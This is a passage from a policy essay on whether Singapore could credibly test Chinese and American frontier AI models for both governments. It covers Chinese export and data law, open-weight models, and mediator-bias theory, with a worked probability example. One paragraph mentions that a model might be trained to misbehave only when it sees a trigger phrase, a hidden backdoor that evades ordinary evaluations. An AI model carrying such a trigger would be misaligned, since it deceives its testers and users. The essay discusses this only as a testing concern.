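China's data rules apply if the developer sends training data or users' conversations along with the model. A company must pass a CAC security assessment before exporting "important data", which covers information whose leak could harm national security or the economy. The 2021 Data Security Law also forbids anyone in China to give data stored there to a foreign court or law enforcement agency without approval. A university laboratory in Singapore is neither a court nor a law enforcement agency, but a lawyer would want to know whether it might pass the data to one.

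Secrecy law is vaguer, and in 2024 China widened its state secrets law to protect "work secrets", which are not state secrets but could cause harm if they leaked. A developer that works for the Chinese armed forces or police could hardly be sure that its model contained no work secrets. People who know secrets also need permission to go abroad. In early 2025 *The Wall Street Journal* reported that officials had advised leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid visiting the United States, so a company might hesitate to send its engineers to Singapore to explain a model.

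Export rules are the most direct obstacle. China keeps a list of technologies that companies may not export without a licence, and in 2020 it added several kinds of AI, including the personalised recommendation software behind apps such as TikTok. The rules cover transfers through technical cooperation as well as sales. It is unclear whether handing over a language model's weights for a two-week test would need a licence, and few companies would want to do it without knowing.

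Chinese officials may intervene in an AI company's business even after it has left the country, as they did with Manus. The founders developed its AI agent in China and moved the company to Singapore in 2025, and Meta agreed to buy it that December. In January 2026, China's commerce ministry announced that it would examine whether the deal complied with the rules on export controls, technology exports and outward investment. The press reported in March that the authorities had barred two of the founders from leaving China, and in April the government blocked the sale.

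A developer gives up much less in a test than in a sale, because it keeps its company and its technology. But Beijing treated Manus's technology as Chinese even after the company had moved to Singapore, and it would surely treat a DeepSeek model on loan to a Singapore laboratory the same way. Singapore's government did not object when Beijing blocked the Manus sale, which may reassure Beijing that Singapore would return the model. An American official would worry that Singapore might also defer to Beijing over material that both powers wanted.

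The developer could avoid some of these problems by letting Singapore's testers send questions to a model hosted in China, or by using the kind of encrypted test that Google DeepMind tried. Either way, its weights and staff would stay in China. Officials would still have to agree, since any of these laws gives them grounds to stop a test they dislike. Whether the law prevents a test therefore depends mostly on whether Beijing wants it to happen.

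### Models that anyone can download

Most of this does not apply to open-weight models. When Moonshot or DeepSeek publishes a model's weights, the transfer happens before a tester in Singapore gets involved. No engineer has to travel, no private data crosses the border, and the developer does not need to know. CAISI ran DeepSeek V4 this way, on rented chips.

Beijing would also find it awkward to complain about foreign tests of China's open models, because it has promoted them as a Chinese contribution to the world. In February 2025 Guo told reporters that China advocated open-source AI to make the technology more accessible (Global Times, *China opposes drawing ideological lines, says FM*, 2025). The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) instead calls open-weight release a deliberate strategy to make other countries dependent on Chinese AI. On either account, China wants foreigners to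 use these models, and those who do will also test them.

Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3, WAICO and the Hugging Face incident* (2026) cites an estimate that 80% of start-ups using open models rely on Chinese ones. It opposes a British ban on such models and argues that governing frontier AI will depend on institutions with technical credibility, such as Britain's AI Security Institute. Singapore's institute could build some of that credibility by testing these open models well and publishing the results, without asking Beijing first.

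The institute might need to ask Washington before buying the chips to run such a model, however. Moonshot's K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. Even compressed to four bits per parameter, its weights would take up 1.4 terabytes, about as much as ten of Nvidia's H200 chips can hold, and a working system needs more memory than that. The November export rule would apply if the institute bought those chips. Renting them from an American cloud company would be less of a problem than with an unreleased model, because K3's weights are already public.

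Downloaded weights also leave out the training data and the filters that a company adds when it runs the model as a commercial service. The House committee warns that Chinese models may behave differently in ways that ordinary evaluations do not detect, for instance if someone has trained a model to misbehave only when it sees a particular phrase. Any developer's model could have such a trigger. Having the weights makes it easier to look for one but does not guarantee that a tester will find it.

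Chinese companies can also stop publishing their models. The committee thinks they have begun to look for ways to make money from the users their free models attracted, and Alibaba already keeps some of its largest Qwen models closed. Washington would most want Singapore to examine an unreleased model with strong hacking abilities, and the laboratory would need both the developer's help and Beijing's permission to do so.

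## Whether a tester that leans to one side can be believed by the other

If Beijing permitted the testing and American companies also sent their models to Singapore, each government would have to decide how far to believe the reports. China would have reason to doubt reports on American systems from a country that buys its fighter aircraft from the United States, but a known leaning damages the credibility of some reports much more than others.

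### Neutrality, impartiality and independence

People who argue about whether Singapore is neutral may be asking whether it takes no side in a dispute (neutrality), judges both sides by the same rule (impartiality), or takes no instructions from either side (independence).

A state can measure impartially without being neutral, and it can be neutral without being fully independent. Norway was not neutral during the Cold War, because it belonged to NATO. But NORSAR, a Norwegian institute that began under a 1968 agreement with the United States, used seismometers to detect nuclear explosions, and these recorded American and Soviet explosions in the same way. Finland was officially neutral, but its independence was limited. In 1961, after Moscow sent a threatening diplomatic note, the main challenger to Finland's president withdrew from the election.

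A tester needs impartiality above all. Independence matters because it protects impartiality, and neutrality matters mostly as a sign that a tester is independent and impartial. That sign can be unreliable. Crypto AG, which sold rigged cipher machines to governments around the world, was based in neutral Switzerland, but the CIA and West German intelligence secretly owned it from 1970.

Singapore's defence ties make it hard to call neutral, and its need for American chips strains its independence somewhat. Neither fact shows that it would score American and Chinese models by different rules. In *Culture in the Mediation of International Disputes*, Carnevale and Choi argue, partly from laboratory research, that a mediator closer to one side can be effective, especially if it acts even-handedly.

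Even an impartial third party can struggle to look impartial, particularly when the two sides are unequal. Svensson (2013), in *Research on Bias in Mediation*, describes Norway's attempt to make peace between Sri Lanka's government and the Tamil Tigers. Norway helped the rebels build an organisation that could negotiate, and many in the Sinhalese majority concluded that it was on the rebels' side. Singapore could have the same trouble. A limit on hacking ability would bind American companies first, because their models are ahead, and Washington might call that unfair. If Singapore set a higher limit to avoid the complaint, Beijing might say that Singapore had fitted the rule to the American models.

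### Why a friend's warning is easier to believe

The political scientist Andrew Kydd makes the best-known argument for biased go-betweens in *Which Side Are You On?* (2003), which compares two warnings. In 1982, after Argentina seized the Falkland Islands, the American secretary of state, Alexander Haig, sent an envoy to tell Argentina's leader, General Galtieri, that Britain would fight. Galtieri replied, "Why are you telling me this? The British won't fight." In 1999, while NATO was bombing Serbia over Kosovo, a Russian envoy, Viktor Chernomyrdin, went to Belgrade. The Russians warned Serbia's president, Slobodan Milosevic, to take the threat of a ground invasion seriously, and he accepted NATO's terms.

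Haig's warning was true, but he sympathised with Britain and would have had reason to give it even if Britain had been bluffing. Russia sympathised with Serbia, so Milosevic could assume that it would not urge him to give way unless he had to. (Other scholars doubt that the invasion threat made much difference.)

Kydd's model extends this to mediators who favour nobody. Two sides are dividing something, and the first doesn't know whether the second would rather fight than accept a small share. A mediator with some information about this advises the first side. If the mediator only wants to prevent a war, it should always say that the second side will fight, because the first side will then offer more, making war less likely. The first side can work this out, so it will ignore the advice. A mediator who also wants the first side to do well has a reason to tell it when the second side is bluffing,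 so the first side can believe the mediator when it says the second side will fight. Favouritism helps only up to a point, because a mediator who cared far more about the first side's share than about avoiding war might hide a real danger.

On this argument, Beijing should be wary if Singapore advises it to hold back a model to avoid a clash with the United States. Singapore would suffer badly from such a clash, so it has a strong reason to advise restraint. A strictly neutral country that wanted peace would also have a strong reason to do so.

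An AI agreement is closer to the problem in Kydd (2005), *The Honest Broker*, a draft of an article published the following year. Two sides must each decide whether to keep a bargain without knowing whether the other will. Each gets 1 if both keep it and 0 if both break it. If only one side keeps it, that side takes a loss, and the other gets a payoff whose size only it knows. Suppose the loss is 0.2 and a side would get 0.9 by cheating while the other keeps the bargain. That side does best if both keep it, but it should do so only if it thinks the other is at least two-thirds likely to do the same. A mediator who knows how each side behaved in the past can raise or lower that estimate.

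In a single round, both sides can believe the mediator only if it would rather the bargain collapsed than either side cheated the other. A mediator that only wants the bargain to succeed will vouch for both sides. A biased mediator can be honest only with the side it favours, so if Singapore favoured the United States in this sense, Washington could believe what it said about China, but Beijing could not believe its assurances about the United States.

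It isn't clear that Singapore favours the United States in this sense. A country that wants to deal with both powers might be unhappy if either one gained a decisive lead by cheating, and then it would have the preferences Kydd thinks an honest broker needs. Beijing would still have to be persuaded that Singapore has those preferences.

### What the evidence on mediators shows

Scholars have disagreed with Kydd partly because they define bias differently. Kydd's unbiased mediator does not care how the two sides divide what they are disputing. In Robert Rauchhaus's model, a neutral mediator prefers an outcome between the two sides' positions, and it can be believed. Burcu Savun's 2008 article on information and bias distinguishes absolute bias, a mediator's leaning towards one side considered alone, from relative bias, which takes account of its relationships with both. *Bias and balance in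 civil war mediation* (Menninga, 2024) reports that Savun argued relative bias matters more to the outcome. By that measure, Beijing should weigh Singapore's defence agreements with the United States against its trade with and investment in China, although it would probably give the defence agreements more weight on a security matter.

The statistical evidence is mixed. In a study of civil wars between 1989 and 2003, Svensson found that mediators biased towards the government were particularly good at getting settlements, while those biased towards the rebels had no effect on whether the two sides settled. Beber (2012), in *International Mediation, Selection Effects, and the Question of Bias*, argues that biased mediators are relatively ineffective, and that the mediators most likely to resolve a dispute are unlikely to take part. If so, simply comparing past cases could mislead, because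 the best potential mediators are often missing from them.

Menninga found that almost half of the civil war mediation efforts between 1989 and 2005 had more than one mediator, and that teams with members leaning towards each side were more likely to reach an agreement. The effect held only for small teams. The finding gives some support to pairing Singapore with a tester that Beijing trusts, although the two would have to report on the same model.

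Most of this evidence applies poorly to AI testing. Biased mediators often succeed because they can put pressure on the side they favor. In 1975 the United States got Israel to accept a withdrawal in the Sinai partly by holding back military aid. Singapore can't put that kind of pressure on the United States. Mediators also usually succeed by getting an agreement signed, whereas a tester can do its job perfectly and cause an agreement to collapse.

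### How a test differs from a mediator's advice

Galtieri couldn't check Haig's warning by repeating his observations, because the warning was a judgment about what British ministers would do. A test of an AI system leaves a record, and another laboratory with access to the model can run the test again. Testing also produces new information. Fey and Ramsay, two political scientists, find that a mediator who only passes on what the two sides have said can't improve matters, because each side will mislead the mediator just as it would mislead its opponent. A tester doesn't have to rely on what the developer says about a model, because it can watch the model break into a practice network.

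But repeating tests protects the two powers unequally. Anyone can rerun a test on an open-weight Chinese model, so a false accusation against DeepSeek would probably not last long. If Singapore wrongly cleared an American model with private weights, Beijing could not discover the mistake unless the agreement let it repeat the test or send observers.

A tester can also commit to a method in advance. *Biased Mediators in Conflict Resolution* (Salamanca, 2023) models a mediator who must follow a plan that both sides know, whereas Kydd's mediators say whatever suits them at the time. A mediator bound in this way can be trusted even if the plan favours one side, because both sides understand what its messages mean.

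In Salamanca's model, where one side holds a secret and the other has to act on it, the direction of a mediator's bias still matters when the two sides' interests are far apart. A mediator who favours the side with the secret will then protect that side by passing on nothing useful, while one who favours the other side can still help. Bias makes no difference to the outcome if their interests are fairly close and the side with the secret is unlikely to exploit it. When Singapore tests an American AI model for Beijing, the Americans hold the secret. A test plan that suited them might still work well for models that could help terrorists, since neither government wants those. It would be less likely to reveal to Beijing a hacking ability that Washington hoped to use.

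### What a biased report is worth

To illustrate how much damage a tester's bias does, suppose China thinks there is a 20% chance that the United States is violating an agreement on AI. Suppose also that an impartial tester reports 90% of real violations and raises a false alarm in 5% of cases where there is no violation.

In 1,000 hypothetical situations like this one, the United States is cheating in 200, and the tester reports 180 of those violations and misses 20. In the other 800, it raises 40 false alarms and correctly gives 760 clean reports. Of the 780 clean reports, 20 are wrong, so a clean report lowers the chance of a violation from 20% to about 2.6%. Of the 220 adverse reports, 180 are right, so an adverse report raises the chance from 20% to about 82%.

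Now suppose that the tester favours Washington and turns half of its adverse reports on the United States into clean ones, whether or not they are correct. It then publishes 90 correct adverse reports and 20 false alarms. An adverse report still means an 82% chance of a violation, because the tester has hidden the same proportion of true and false alarms. But 110 of the 890 clean reports now miss a violation, so a clean report lowers the chance of one only to about 12%.

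Next, take tests of Chinese systems. Washington also starts from a 20% chance of a violation, and the tester still reports 90% of real ones, but it is too ready to accuse China and raises false alarms in 15% of clean cases. It now makes 120 false accusations alongside 180 correct ones, so an adverse report means only a 60% chance of a violation. A clean report still means about 3%. (Kydd's biased mediator would not do this, since false alarms don't help its friend. A tester might if it thought that bad news about China would please American officials.)

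| Who is reading, and about what | Tester's behaviour | Chance of a violation after a clean report | After an adverse report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beijing, about American systems | Impartial | 2.6% | 82% |
| Beijing, about American systems | Hides half of adverse reports | 12% | 82% |
| Washington, about Chinese systems | Raises false alarms in 15% of clean cases | 3% | 60% |

A report loses force when its finding matches the tester's leaning. If a tester leans towards Washington, its clean reports on American systems and adverse reports on Chinese ones are less convincing. Its adverse reports on American systems and clean reports on Chinese ones keep nearly all their force. Kydd mentions a similar result from a 1985 article by Randall Calvert, that advice is highly informative when it goes against the adviser's known bias.

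So Beijing could take Singapore's word that the United States was cheating, and a Chinese company could show American customers a clean report from Singapore without much fear that they would dismiss it. But if China is to hold back a dangerous model because the Americans are holding back theirs, Beijing also has to believe a clean report on the United States, and Singapore's lean towards the United States damages the credibility of that report most.

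How much this bias matters depends on how sure Beijing needs to be. Suppose Beijing will hold back its own model only if the chance of American cheating is below 10%. A clean report from the impartial tester would be enough, but one from the tester that hides half of its bad news would not. Beijing could accept a tester that hid up to about 37% of its bad news. If Beijing had initially put the chance of cheating at 50%, a clean report from the impartial tester would still leave it at nearly 10%, and one from the tester that hides half would leave it at 36%.

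### When the example fails

The example assumes that the tester hides bad news at random, but a biased tester would probably choose which findings to hide. If it hid half of the real violations and none of the false alarms, the chance that an adverse report was correct would fall from 82% to 69%. A timid tester might instead publish only the cases it could prove beyond doubt, which would raise that chance above 82%.

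It also assumes that the tester lies by issuing a clean report. Many officials who would never issue a false report might still delay a bad one indefinitely. If every report is due on a fixed date, a delay exposes the tester. In the example, a missing report would be as alarming as an adverse one, and clean reports would again mean a chance of only 2.6%.

The assumption most likely to fail is that Beijing knows how far the tester leans. Suppose it thinks Singapore is equally likely to be completely honest or to hide every adverse report on the United States. A single clean report would still lower the chance of a violation to 12%, as it did when Beijing knew that Singapore hid half. But if Singapore tested the same American system three times, with independent errors, and reported it clean each time, the chance would stay at about 12%, because a tester that hides everything would also have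 given three clean reports. If Beijing knew that Singapore hid half of its adverse reports, the three reports would lower the chance to about 4%.

In that situation, extra clean reports give Beijing little reason to trust Singapore, but a single adverse report on an American system could give it a strong one. Such a report would show that Singapore didn't hide everything, so Beijing could put more faith in its later clean reports. Beijing would have to check that the finding mattered, since a tester could publish a minor embarrassment to make itself look honest. Singapore might also become harsher on American models than on Chinese ones to prove its independence, which would make its adverse reports on American models somewhat less convincing.

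Beijing may not reason this way. Security officials often plan for the worst case, in which a clean report from an American partner gives them no assurance, though they might still act on an adverse one.

### Reputation against pressure

Singapore would have a strong reason to be honest if it expected to go on testing for both powers. In a repeated version of the trust-building model, a mediator loses its job if it vouches for a side that then cheats. Kydd finds that this can keep a moderately biased mediator honest, but not one that gains enough from its friend's cheating to outweigh the loss of the job. Kydd also cites a study of 364 mediation efforts since 1945, which found that mediators did better when they had a continuing relationship with the parties. Svensson makes a similar point about mediators from inside a conflict, who have to live with the parties afterwards and so can't risk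 misleading them. Singapore can't leave the region either, though it is not inside the rivalry in the same sense.

If Singapore hid an American violation and the truth came out, it would lose Beijing's trust. American officials, having seen it give way to pressure, could expect it to do the same for China one day. Other governments would have less reason to use its laboratories, and its companies' certificates might be worth less in unrelated fields.

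Hiding an adverse report would damage Singapore's reputation only if someone found out, whereas issuing it would certainly displease the United States, perhaps within days. If a hidden report had a one-in-ten chance of coming to light, exposure would have to hurt Singapore more than ten times as much as American displeasure before honesty was the better course. Washington would hardly care about a report on a chatbot's medical advice, so Singapore's concern for its reputation should easily outweigh any fear of American displeasure. But if a report accused the United States of breaking a security agreement, Washington could threaten Singapore's supply of chips. Kydd contrasts Scandinavian countries, which mediate repeatedly, with President Clinton at Camp David in 2000, who stood to gain enormously from one success and had little prospect of another such chance. Singapore's ordinary testing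 is more like the Scandinavian mediation, but a single accusation against a superpower might be more like Camp David.

Singapore would also face pressure from China, but threats from the two sides would not necessarily cancel out. Singapore might avoid firm findings about either power and write inconclusive reports that help neither.

Pressure on Singapore's testers to hide violations would help Washington if it were cheating on the agreement. If it were complying, the pressure would hurt it by making Singapore's clean reports less believable to Beijing. In the example, if the tester hid half of its adverse findings, a clean report would still leave Beijing seeing a 12% chance that the United States was cheating, even if it had done nothing wrong. American officials who expected to comply would therefore have a reason to give up some of their leverage in advance, for instance by promising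 that an adverse report would not affect Singapore's chip licences. Beijing could learn something from whether they were willing to make that promise.
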